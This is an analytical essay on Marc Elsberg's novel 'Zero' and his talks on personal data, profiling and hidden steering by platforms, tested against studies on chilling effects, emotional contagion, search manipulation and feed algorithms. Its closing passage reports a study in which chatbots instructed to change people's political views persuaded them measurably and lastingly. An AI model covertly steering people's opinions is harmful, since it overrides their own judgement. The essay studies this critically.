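# Marc Elsberg's interviews and talks on personal data, surveillance and the power of tech platforms

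## Who is Marc Elsberg, and where did he speak about data after "Zero"?

Marc Elsberg, whose real name is Marcus Rafelsberger, is an Austrian novelist who writes thrillers about science and technology. He was born in Vienna in 1967 and became widely known in 2012 with "Blackout", a novel about a collapse of Europe's power supply that has sold more than 1.8 million copies in the German-speaking countries. "Zero", published in 2014, is about an internet platform that collects its users' data and steers them with advice. After it came out, Elsberg argued in two talks, a published lecture and an interview that privacy is a condition of political power and that companies were taking it away from citizens.

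Before he could make a living from novels, Marc Elsberg worked in advertising. According to his website, he was a strategy consultant and creative director in Vienna and Hamburg and wrote a column for the Austrian daily Der Standard. The site also says that he started out as a graphic designer and turned to writing because designers only pretty up what other people have written. *Marc Elsberg* (2014), a short profile by the German broadcaster DW, still described him in December 2014 as "Advertising strategist, author". His first novel, "Saubermann" (2000), is a satire in which a detergent's advertising mascot becomes president.

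Elsberg's career as an advertising strategist bears on his subject. Strategists find out what people want and try to shift it slightly in a client's favour, ideally without anyone noticing. In *Macht und Wert* (Power and Value), the lecture text he published in 2016, Elsberg describes companies doing much the same with far better tools. He pictures a crowd of marketers, psychologists, statisticians and insurers who follow each of us around, measure us, put a price on our foreheads and sell us to the highest bidder in real time. The image is lurid, but anyone in advertising would recognise how online ad space is bought. While a web page loads, an exchange sends out information about the visitor, advertisers' programs bid against one another within a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears. The winner has bought a chance to show somebody an advertisement, which Elsberg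 stretches into the sale of the person. He never mentions his old job in the lecture, though it helps to explain his approach.

### Personal data, profiling and scoring

Meyer-Ebrecht (2016) recalls in *Selbstbestimmt war gestern?* (roughly, "Is self-determination a thing of the past?") that German loan officers used to rely on personal knowledge of the customer, a feel for people and, in the end, gut instinct. Today, he writes, no officer wants to answer for a loan without first checking the customer's rating at Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau.

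The customer's address, bank accounts, existing loans and unpaid bills are personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. A credit bureau can estimate how likely this customer is to repay from these records and from whether earlier borrowers with similar records repaid. Using a person's data to infer traits or predict behaviour in this way is called profiling. The estimate is itself personal data, although the customer never supplied it and may not know it exists. Scoring reduces the profile to a number that somebody else, here the bank, uses to make a decision.

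Meyer-Ebrecht is a retired professor of image processing and deputy chairman of FIfF, a German association of computing professionals concerned with the social effects of their work. He thinks that, given enough data, the machine will probably judge correctly in statistical terms. But it judges an individual correctly only if the data it learned from are representative of that person's case. An unusual customer has little basis for disputing the decision, because people can mostly no longer trace the criteria behind it. Elsberg uses the same example in his lecture, asking how Schufa really arrives at the judgement that decides whether we may buy something.

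### The scenario of "Zero"

Freemee, the company at the centre of the novel, moves from judging people to advising them. It pays users for their data and tells them how to live. Meyer-Ebrecht, who had meant to write an ordinary review of the book but ended up with an essay on machines that decide for us, describes how the platform works. Freemee collects data on users' contacts, movements, surroundings, bodily measurements and feelings. In return it promises better marks at school, recognition and advice in every situation. The advice arrives by text message. One message tells a pupil to practise more maths for tomorrow's test instead of relaxing. Another recommends a cooler haircut, which a certain Henry would probably like, and a third suggests jogging more regularly because the user has been rather short of breath lately.

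The plot device works only because none of these messages is sinister. The algorithms use so much information about a user's life that each suggestion fits what the user was already doing and wanting. Following it feels like the user's own decision, and people gradually let the platform guide them. Whoever runs the platform can then adjust the algorithms to push users gently, without their noticing, in a chosen direction. Users have no obvious way to tell which suggestions have been adjusted. In the novel the consequences are lethal. According to the English publisher's summary on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Code Zero*, thousands of teenagers sign up for advice on what to eat, how to dress and whom to befriend, and nobody asks what Freemee does with the data until hundreds of users begin to take their own lives.

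Elsberg's other invention is ManRank, a public ranking of all people by value. In the lecture he introduces it as a companion to the Forbes list of the richest, covering the remaining 99 per cent as well. He presents it as the logical extension of systems that already existed, such as Klout, which scored people's influence on social media. ManRank covers the whole person and everyone can look it up, whereas a bank consults a credit score for a limited purpose and the customer's neighbours do not see it. The characters can also trade these personal values on an exchange, where someone's attitudes, wishes and dreams become a curve like a company's stock price. The higher the price of the share called "I", the more influence its owner has in society, which reminds Elsberg of the days when only men of property could vote.

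Elsberg treats the market in ManRank shares as the end point of data sovereignty, the idea that people should control their own data and be able to profit from it. Many critics of the platforms support this idea. One of the novel's characters calls it just another business model, and Elsberg quotes the line with approval in the lecture. He adds that companies that let people collect and sell their own data did not yet exist when he drafted the book. The first of them had started up by the time of the lecture.

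The warnings in Elsberg's *ZERO* (2014) come from Zero, an anonymous group of activists who appear in their videos as a single figure with a constantly changing face. In the opening chapter, they fly camera drones at the President of the United States during his holiday and broadcast his panic live. Cynthia Bonsant, a newspaper journalist who distrusts new gadgets, has to report on the hunt for them. Her editor gives her data glasses that project information from her phone into her field of view. In London, a bored teenager uses such glasses to scan passers-by and chase a suspect. A shooting follows, and the trail leads Cynthia to Freemee.

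The novel appeared the year after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the mass surveillance of telephone and internet traffic. Zero's video begins with this surveillance. With heavy irony, the speaker praises governments for the wonderful systems they have built to protect their citizens, and names PRISM, XKEYSCORE and TEMPORA, all known from Snowden's documents, and INDECT, a European research project on automated surveillance. On his website, Elsberg jokingly answers "Ask the NSA" when asked for five things that readers do not know about him.

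The speaker then turns from the state to companies and imagines the police requiring everyone to carry a small box that constantly reports where they are and what they are doing. People would refuse, the speaker says, yet they buy such a box from a phone maker. The comparison leaves out an important difference: the police can arrest someone based on what the box reports, and a phone maker cannot. PRISM had made that difference look smaller, because the NSA used it to obtain data held by American internet companies. Zero adds that the firms know you better than any secret service does, and better than you know yourself. The video ends with a demand to break up the "Datenkraken" (literally "data octopuses"), a derogatory German term for data-hungry companies.

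Elsberg's talks can be compared with *ZERO* to see how far he shares its characters' views. The novel alone can't establish this, since characters don't necessarily speak for their author and the publisher states at the front that the book makes no claim to be factual. In a speech after the London shooting, printed at the front of the e-book, the activist declines to blame the boy, arguing that banks, supermarkets and carmakers are hunting people too. In the lecture, Elsberg himself asks whether we should call data collection a manhunt and the trade in data human trafficking. He also shares Zero's view that private companies are a greater threat than the state, but he does not repeat the demand to break them up.

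### The talks, the lecture and the interview

The main statements in which Elsberg speaks about data for himself fall into a short period.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Language | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2014 | Talk at the Forum Privatheit, Berlin | Included Johanna Wanka, a federal minister | German, as published | Only what went into the 2016 text |
| Autumn 2015 | Talk at ETH Zurich | A congress on data protection and privacy | German, as published | Only what went into the 2016 text |
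| 2016 | Lecture text, *Macht und Wert* | Readers of his website | German | Complete |
| Undated, between "Zero" (2014) and "Helix" (October 2016) | Interview with Deutsche Telekom | Visitors to the company's website | English | Complete in English |

The Berlin audience was influential. The Forum Privatheit is a research network on privacy, and Wanka headed the ministry that funded it, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research. It is uncertain exactly what she heard, because Elsberg describes the published text as based on both talks, and it shows signs of rewriting. He addresses people who are "reading this article". He also mentions China's Social Credit System, a government scheme for rating citizens, as something announced in 2015, so that sentence, at least in its present form, is later than the Berlin talk. He thanks Nikolaus Forgó, a legal scholar who specialises in data protection,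 for an exchange of views while he was writing. The text is therefore good evidence of what Elsberg thought by 2016, but weaker evidence of what he told the minister in 2014. As a charitable explanation for why democratic institutions fail to act, he suggests that they do not know the "Neuland" (uncharted territory), a word Chancellor Angela Merkel was widely mocked for applying to the internet in 2013. It is unclear whether he made this joke about Merkel in front of Wanka, a minister in her government.

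Deutsche Telekom's interview, *Marc Elsberg*, is gentler. It is undated, but Elsberg names gene technology as the topic of his next thriller, which was "Helix". The English text is probably a translation, because he discusses a German slogan for one of his books and the English is given in brackets. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, has its own interest in how the public feels about digital technology, and the introduction describes Elsberg's view of digitization as surprisingly positive. He calls himself "a big fan of progress" and worries about growing hostility to technology in the German-speaking countries, but he also warns of an autocratic surveillance society and gives some advice on protecting one's data.

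The interview differs from the lecture mostly in tone, since in the lecture too Elsberg insists that these technologies do a great deal of good and even save lives. The interview also summarizes the lecture's main economic argument. Elsberg says that once feelings and values can be measured, they can be divided into units and priced, and the argument about what a society values then moves from politics to the market. Two instructions to the editor, each reading "If too long, drop this passage", were mistakenly left in the online text, one before a passage on job losses through automation and the other before the sentences about politics and the market.

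The English hardback of *Zero* came out in July 2018, four years after the German edition and a few months after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Barry Forshaw, in a Guardian review quoted on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Zero*, pointed out that Elsberg had written the novel before the scandal. The lecture also predates the scandal, as well as the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which began to apply in May 2018.

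## Why does Elsberg call data collection a question of power?

Elsberg opens the lecture with the common argument that people who have nothing to hide can let their data be collected. He replies that privacy is about more than dark secrets, and that anyone who talks about privacy is also talking about power. His argument can be arranged in five steps.

1. Power is the ability to assert one's own interests.
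2. People develop their own thoughts and interests partly in seclusion, where nobody presses them to conform. This is the private sphere.
3. People under constant observation feel pressure to conform, and surveillance stifles their individuality.
4. Privacy is therefore both a sign of power and a condition of it.
5. Whoever destroys other people's privacy gains power over them.

Elsberg supports the fourth step with history. The elite slept in their own rooms while ordinary people shared sleeping quarters. As the middle classes grew in the 19th and 20th centuries, power passed from monarchs to citizens, and privacy changed from a privilege into a human right. He thinks these changes were connected. This history is a little too neat, since Louis XIV of France, one of the most powerful people in history, got out of bed each morning in front of his courtiers.

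The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four, because taking away somebody's privacy may weaken that person without making anyone else stronger. The watcher gains only by learning something and using it, and Elsberg explains how by ranking three ways of exercising power. Violence is the most primitive, and authoritarian regimes mostly rely on it when they destroy privacy. Democratic societies prefer rules and structures that their members keep to, which he calls "governmentality", a word he borrows from the philosopher Michel Foucault. Parliaments make such rules, and so do companies when an innovation changes how a market works. He ranks highest the ability to steer other people's feelings, ideas and wishes, and so their actions, without their noticing. His motto for this is "let them think it was their idea".

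This highest form of power is a problem for his definition. Suppose a platform gives a woman the wish to go jogging, and she goes. She has asserted her interest, so by the first step she has power, yet Elsberg would call her powerless. He therefore has to separate her own interests from those somebody has planted, and he uses the private sphere to do it. Her own interests are the ones she would form with nobody watching or influencing her. The idea is reasonable but hard to apply, because parents, friends and advertising posters were shaping people's wishes long before the internet.

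This ranking is why Elsberg fears private companies more than the state. The state has the power of rules and structures, while companies can command people's thoughts on a mass scale. He suggests that the state's monopoly on force really belongs to the companies that can decide its elections. This claim depends on how well platforms can manipulate people and on whether rival companies would want the same winner.

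His point about unequal knowledge is easier to defend. He cites a ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice sided with the credit bureau Schufa and treated the methods for rating people as trade secrets. He complains that companies are allowed to know everything about us, while we aren't allowed to know about them. A bank that can see a customer's finances has an advantage if the customer can't see how the bank judges them, even if nobody is being manipulated.

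### Does surveillance make people conform?

Elsberg says that surveillance demonstrably leads to conformity and refers to "countless experiments" on the pressure to conform, without naming one. The best known are those of the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Asch asked participants to say aloud which of three lines matched another in length, after several people working for him had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. The pressure came from hearing what everybody else said, and a company that silently logs website visits doesn't apply that pressure. Another version of the experiment supports Elsberg's claim better, because participants conformed much less when they could write their answers down privately.

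Experiments on being watched come closer to his claim. According to *Big brother*, a 2024 paper on surveillance and visual perception, many studies have found that people who think they are being watched give and share more, and steal, cheat and litter less. *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating* (2018) describes an experiment by Van Rompay and colleagues in which a visible camera made people readier to help others, but only if they had a strong need for approval, and only in ways that the camera could record. This is conformity of a kind, since people moved towards what others approve of. But it is a long way from stifled individuality, because someone who picks up litter for the camera may keep all their opinions.

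The most detailed evidence on what people read comes from *Chilling Effects* (2016), in which the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether readers avoided sensitive Wikipedia articles after June 2013, when the press first reported on Snowden's documents. A "chilling effect" occurs when people refrain from something lawful because they fear the consequences. Penney added up the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English-language articles matching terms that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism. To check that readers considered these topics sensitive, he had 415 people rate them, according to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017). One question was whether they would be likely to delete their browser history after reading about a topic.

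Penney then fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. A gap between the lines at June 2013 would suggest a sudden effect, and a change in slope would suggest a lasting one. With all 48 articles included, views fell immediately by more than 30 per cent. Fighting in Gaza had distorted this figure by raising views of the article on Hamas from about 72,000 in an ordinary month to about 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. Penney therefore repeated the analysis without that article and added several comparisons.

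| English Wikipedia articles | Immediate change, June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | Down just under 25% | Turned from rising to falling |
| All articles | Down 15% | Still rising |
| The 30 most sensitive on terrorism | Down about 26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| Domestic security | Down 19%, or 7% with a statistical correction; neither significant | No significant change |
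| Infrastructure | Down 2%, not significant | No significant change |

Subtracting the general fall of 15 per cent leaves a fall of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. This is much less than the first figure of 30 per cent, but Penney points out that it is twice the 5 per cent fall that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found in Google searches for sensitive terms. The Signpost praises the careful method but notes that the study counts only views from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to their phones. That move could explain a slow decline, but hardly a sudden drop in one month that did not affect the infrastructure articles. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have made the fall look steeper by raising interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations.

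Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* mentions an earlier analysis in which the dip ended after a few months. Tucker (2021), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, summarizes the research since Snowden as showing a meaningful chilling effect, including on Google searches and Wikipedia use. Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, comes closer to Elsberg because it proposes a "conformity theory" of these effects and counts corporations among those who cause them. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney says that people under threat censor and restrain themselves "for self-protective reasons".

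People have an obvious reason to protect themselves when an intelligence agency is watching them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) concedes that targeted advertising involves no threat of punishment, but cites Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which considered uncertainty enough to change behaviour, because people who don't know whether somebody is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention by it. This reasoning plausibly extends from the state to companies, but Penney's numbers don't test that, because his readers had just learnt about surveillance by the NSA.

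There is also a tension within the lecture, because people conform when they know they are being watched, while Elsberg's highest form of power works because they notice nothing. Elsberg could answer that most users know vaguely that companies track them but still don't notice a particular nudge. That seems right, but conformity and steering are then separate harms, and his case against companies rests mainly on steering. The evidence gives even less support to his warning to businesses that surveillance kills the creativity innovation depends on, since none of these studies measured creativity.

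### From values to prices

Elsberg's second argument is about value, the other half of the lecture's title. The German word "Werte" covers moral values such as honesty and courage as well as financial assets, and Elsberg thinks that data analysis is fusing the two meanings. Companies used to know only that people would feel desire, fear or loyalty to their families, but now they can find out how strongly people feel these things and so put a price on them. Oscar Wilde joked that people know the price of everything and the value of nothing, but Elsberg says that today we know the price of every value.

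He concludes from this that privacy, which was part of what gave citizens power, has moved from politics into the economy in practice, though not yet in law, and that values have moved with it. In the short version of the argument he gave Deutsche Telekom, he names social security, family and partnership models as values that will become little more than goods. He also advises being careful with data and taking a more active part in public debate, without "hysterical wrangling on both sides".

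The argument is weakest where it moves from measuring a value to pricing it. An advertiser who bids to reach an ambitious jogger is paying for a chance to sell running shoes. Advertisers will probably pay more for the richer of two equally ambitious joggers, so the price is a poor measure of what ambition is worth. Data markets also haven't taken over the decision of how high pensions should be. The argument works better for insurance. An insurer that gives discounts to customers who wear a fitness tracker is helping to decide who should bear the cost of poor health, and voters might have wanted to decide that themselves.

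Elsberg makes the argument more personal with images such as the auction of people. On the novel's stock exchange, citizens become "shares of this society", a pun that works only in German, where "Gesellschaft" means both society and company. He calls the result the total "Ich-AG" (Me Inc.), a term Germans knew from a government grant for unemployed people who set up their own businesses. People would join such an exchange willingly, because better data make a person worth more. Since nobody wants to be worth less, they monitor and improve themselves, "whatever 'better' means". He grants that everyone could at least see the prices on the exchange, unlike in today's barter of data for services, which he calls primitive and opaque.

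Elsberg compares his fictional public ranking to China's Social Credit System, which he sees as a first step towards similar control of the whole population, without the commercial element. This view was common at the time, but it is misleading. The Chinese government published its plan in June 2014, not in 2015, and the plan covered companies, courts and officials as well as individuals. The system became mostly a collection of separate records and blacklists. The best-known list names people who have failed to comply with court judgments and bars them from buying tickets for flights and high-speed trains. Some cities experimented with points for residents, but China has no national score for every citizen.

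In January 2015, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, a commercial score that foreign reports often confused with the government's scheme. In Elsberg's ranking of power, the blacklists belong with rules and structures. They work because people know about the penalty, so they are a poor example of control that nobody notices.

### Is trading in data like trading in people?

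Elsberg takes the value argument furthest when he asks whether the data trade is human trafficking. Civilised societies have outlawed serfdom, slavery and trafficking because forcible control over a person's body violates human dignity. He argues that identity is the mental equivalent of the body, so perhaps the law should treat it the same way. He supports this with genetics, where a person's code is pure information but the person could not exist without it. In his view, the information is therefore the person and can belong only to them. Identical twins are a difficult case for this view because they are two people with practically the same code.

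Elsberg himself recognizes the objection that a trader can sell a human body only once at a time, while companies can take information about us over and over without our noticing. He still calls this theft and compares it with the theft of intellectual property, where a song stays in the composer's head even though the thieves have it too. That comparison addresses copying but not coercion, which is a large part of the crime of trafficking because victims can't leave. A man whose profile an advertiser has bought may have suffered a different wrong, since he can go home as usual and may never hear of the purchase.

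Comparing personal data to intellectual property also creates problems for Elsberg. Copyright protects what somebody has created, whereas a missed loan payment is a fact about a customer and a bank, which both have reasons to remember it. Moreover, authors make their living by selling rights in their work, so if personal data were like a novel, the obvious remedy would be a fair royalty. That comes close to the data sovereignty he dismisses as just another business model. The editorial in APuZ (2019), a German journal of politics and contemporary history, asks whether anyone can own goods that people can copy endlessly. Timo Daum (2026), who writes from the left, argues in *Teil des Problems* (Part of the Problem) that privacy has always been about property and that data protection regulates the business of surveillance capitalism. If he is right, Elsberg can't simply treat privacy as a political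 matter opposed to the market.

The useful idea in the trafficking image is that some things should not be for sale even when buyer and seller agree. Elsberg makes this point better with his comparison to the ban on selling one's vote.

### Elsberg and Zuboff

Daum's term "surveillance capitalism" comes from Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist whose book made it widely known a few years after Elsberg's talks. Elsberg doesn't use it in the lecture or in the interview with Deutsche Telekom, though he may have done so in other interviews. He says that the power he describes belongs to the ideology of the unlimited free market, not to a technology. Zuboff likewise insists, in her essay in APuZ, that surveillance capitalism is distinct from digital technology, which could exist without it. She traces it to decisions at Google between 2001 and 2004, when the company needed money after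 the dotcom crash and began using its records of users' behaviour to predict which advertisements they would click on. Elsberg gives no such account of how the business began.

Elsberg and Zuboff differ on what companies sell. Elsberg says it is the person, or the person's values. Zuboff rejects the saying that users of free services are the product. In her account, companies treat human experience as free raw material, turn the data they don't need for improving the service into predictions, and sell these to other businesses. She compares the companies to poachers who take the ivory and leave the elephant's carcass behind. The Intercept (2019) summarizes her view as saying that the predictions go to the highest bidder so that somebody can alter the future they describe. Her account fits the online advertising market better than Elsberg's auction of people does, and it avoids his difficulty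 with bodies and copies. It also explains why a company might move from watching people to steering them. Zuboff argues that the surest way to make a prediction come true is to push people towards the predicted behaviour.

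## Can companies steer people without their noticing, as he says?

Elsberg's case against companies depends on hidden steering, the highest of the three forms of power he describes. He makes three claims about it in the lecture, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Platforms can change their users' emotions without the users noticing.
2. Google and Facebook can decide elections. He adds in brackets "or only could?" and asks who knows.
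3. Apps that give advice will direct what people do as well as what they think, and so turn them into "puppets on chains of algorithms" (in German the phrase rhymes).

### From data to behaviour

All three claims assume roughly the same mechanism. A company profiles its users, and its software uses each profile to decide which posts, search results or suggestions a person sees first. The person chooses from these, and the company records the choice and adjusts the next selection. Controlling the order is often enough to steer the choice, because people rarely look far down a list. Meyer-Ebrecht notes that a search engine returns thousands of hits and that we usually look at barely a handful.

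Elsberg's clearest example is the sat-nav. He asks whether it takes us to our destination by the fastest route, or past a petrol station whose owner has a deal with the sat-nav's operator. Suppose the fastest route takes 30 minutes, but the operator recommends one past the petrol station that takes 31. Hardly anyone notices the lost minute, and most drivers go past the station without stopping. A few see the sign, remember that the tank is half empty and pull in. They would honestly say that stopping was their own idea. If one driver in a hundred does this, a million such journeys bring the owner 10,000 customers.

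Elsberg names no company that does this, but his example shows that hidden steering requires little. The advice can be almost as good as honest advice, and the operator needs to know only where the driver is and where they are going. The wrong is that the payment is secret, so labelling the route as sponsored would remove most of it. A suspicious driver can also compare the route with another sat-nav's. The pupil in "Zero" whom Freemee advises to get a cooler haircut can't check the advice this way, because haircuts have no objective measure like travel time.

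In 2015 nine experts, including the economist Bruno Frey and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, published a similar warning in German. Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) call the danger "Big Nudging" in *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* (Digital Democracy Instead of Data Dictatorship), a reprint of that appeal. Nudging means influencing people through the way their choices are presented, without forbidding anything. Big data lets a company or government fit the nudge to the person. Helbing and colleagues write that suggestions often fit so well that other people's decisions feel like our own, which is very close to Elsberg's motto.

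The nine are less sure than Elsberg that anybody can control the results. They concede that manipulative technology has so far worked only in part, and that nobody knows how to use this "digital magic wand" properly. A suggestion that doesn't already suit the person will also stand out, so opinion across a whole society can shift only slowly. This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that whoever controls the technology can win elections. It also suggests that hidden steering is limited, and should work best on people already close to doing what the company wants.

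### Can a platform change how its users feel?

For the first claim, Elsberg cites an experiment that became public shortly after "Zero" came out, in which he says Facebook secretly steered the emotions of hundreds of thousands of users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. At the time of the study, Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two were at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, they altered the News Feed, the page on which users see their friends' posts, for 689,003 people.

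Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Some users then saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a chance of being left out, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent depending on the user. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages. Control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

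| Posts removed from the feed | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | Down 0.1 percentage points | Up 0.04 points |
| Some negative posts | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points |

The largest of these changes was one word in a thousand. Psychologists often compare effects by dividing the change by the normal variation between people, and here the result was 0.02 at most. If 100 people stood in order of how cheerfully they write, this effect would move somebody in the middle by less than one place. Kramer and his colleagues argue that small effects add up, and that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That is true across all users, but it doesn't mean that Facebook could put a particular user in a bad mood. Words are also an imperfect measure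 of feelings. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may keep quiet about a promotion and still be delighted with it.

The scandal was about consent. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. In July 2014 Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern* but did not withdraw the paper. He accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but he was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

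That objection holds however small the effect was. Users learnt of the experiment only because the researchers published it, which supports Elsberg's complaint about secrecy better than the results support his claim about emotions. Helbing and colleagues mention that the dating site OkCupid had also admitted to experimenting on its users.

Ten years later Hancock took part in a better test, this time with volunteers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 Americans who installed a browser extension. For a week the extension moved hostile political posts down some participants' feeds and added such posts to others'. Participants reported their own feelings in short surveys within the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about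 5 points among those shown fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those shown more, and sadness moved by about 4 points in the same directions. By the survey after the experiment, the effects on emotion were no longer significant.

When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. So a modest form of Elsberg's first claim is right. Whoever ranks a feed can make people somewhat angrier for a while, and most won't know why, even when they know they are in an experiment.

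### Can Google and Facebook decide elections?

Elsberg says "experiments" support his second claim but doesn't identify them. Two experiments were prominent at the time, one on Facebook and one on search engines.

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button reading "I Voted". Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, compared these users with about 613,000 who saw no message. Because people might claim to have voted when they hadn't, the researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw the message with their friends' pictures. The same message without the pictures had no effect. Counting close friends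 who voted as a result, the researchers estimated 340,000 additional votes. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout.

Facebook showed the message to almost everyone, so it had no obvious reason to favour either party. A partisan version would show it only to one side's supporters. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. With an effect of 0.39 points, a platform would have had to show the message to about 138,000 supporters of his opponent, Al Gore, to produce 538 extra votes. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, but the calculation still makes Elsberg's claim plausible for a very close election. Users would see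 the message without knowing that their neighbours hadn't received it.

Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, tested whether search rankings can influence whom people vote for. Undecided voters looked up candidates with a search engine that ranked pages favouring one of them higher. Support for that candidate rose by 20 per cent or more, meaning that if 50 out of 100 people preferred the candidate before searching, at least 60 did afterwards. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it. According to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*, one of the experiments involved real undecided voters during an Indian election, and the shift there was about 12 per cent.

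Epstein and Robertson use such figures to calculate the margin below which a search engine might determine the winner. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters use the internet and a tenth of those are undecided. They make up 8 per cent of the electorate, with 4 per cent leaning each way. If biased search results increase one candidate's support in this group by 20 per cent, the split becomes 4.8 to 3.2 per cent. That lead of 1.6 points is larger than the winning margin in many elections. But the calculation holds only if every undecided voter sees the biased results, the effect lasts until polling day, and the other side's advertisements, television news and conversations with relatives don't cancel it out.

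Researchers have since replicated the basic effect several times, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, itself a replication. The paper also notes that in an experiment from the original research, with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6 per cent who recognized the bias shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest did. Elsberg stresses that we would not notice such manipulation, but noticing it may not protect us much.

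Experiments on real feeds come closer to everyday life than a short session with an unfamiliar search engine. During the 2020 US election, academics ran such experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that showed users less from sources that shared their politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation by paying users to switch between the two feeds that X offered.

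| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 | Newest posts first, for up to three months | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | 23,377 Facebook users, 2020 | About a third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change on eight measures |
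| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 X users, 2023 | Ranked feed instead of newest first, for seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 X users, 2023 | Newest first instead of ranked feed, for seven weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts, for one week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party, out of 100 |

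An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move somebody in the middle of a line of 100 people by about five places. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and users who turn it off still see posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps to explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, both on X and in the Meta experiments. If they are right, the null results from 2020 are less reassuring than they look, because those users had already spent years with the algorithm. But the two groups on X had initially chosen different feeds and may have differed in other ways too.

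The Meta experiments have another gap. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and everybody sees those posts, including users with a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this problem, which experiments on individual users cannot easily solve.

None of this shows that a platform has decided an election. On X, people's opinions on current issues changed, but the party they identified with did not. The closest this research comes to measuring an effect on vote choice is a 2020 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people left Facebook altogether. Their reported support for Trump fell, but not by enough to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. To decide an election, a platform's influence must favour one side, persist despite everything else in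 the campaign and exceed the winning margin in the places that determine the result. It would also have to be deliberate to fit Elsberg's definition of power, and a ranking may favour conservative posts simply because they attract clicks. His bracket, "or only could?", is therefore the most accurate part of the claim. Google or Facebook probably could tip a very close election, but these experiments give no evidence that either has done so.

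### Can advice direct what people do?

The apps Elsberg had in mind count steps, help with dieting and coach people for job applications. He imagines their promise as "follow our advice" and you will become fitter, richer and "a sex god". Chatbots have since become much more capable advisers than those apps, and researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade people.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements on British politics before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two now outdated OpenAI models, were respectively 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The conversations shifted ratings by about ten points on a 100-point scale, compared with about seven for the message. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's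 effect remained a month later.

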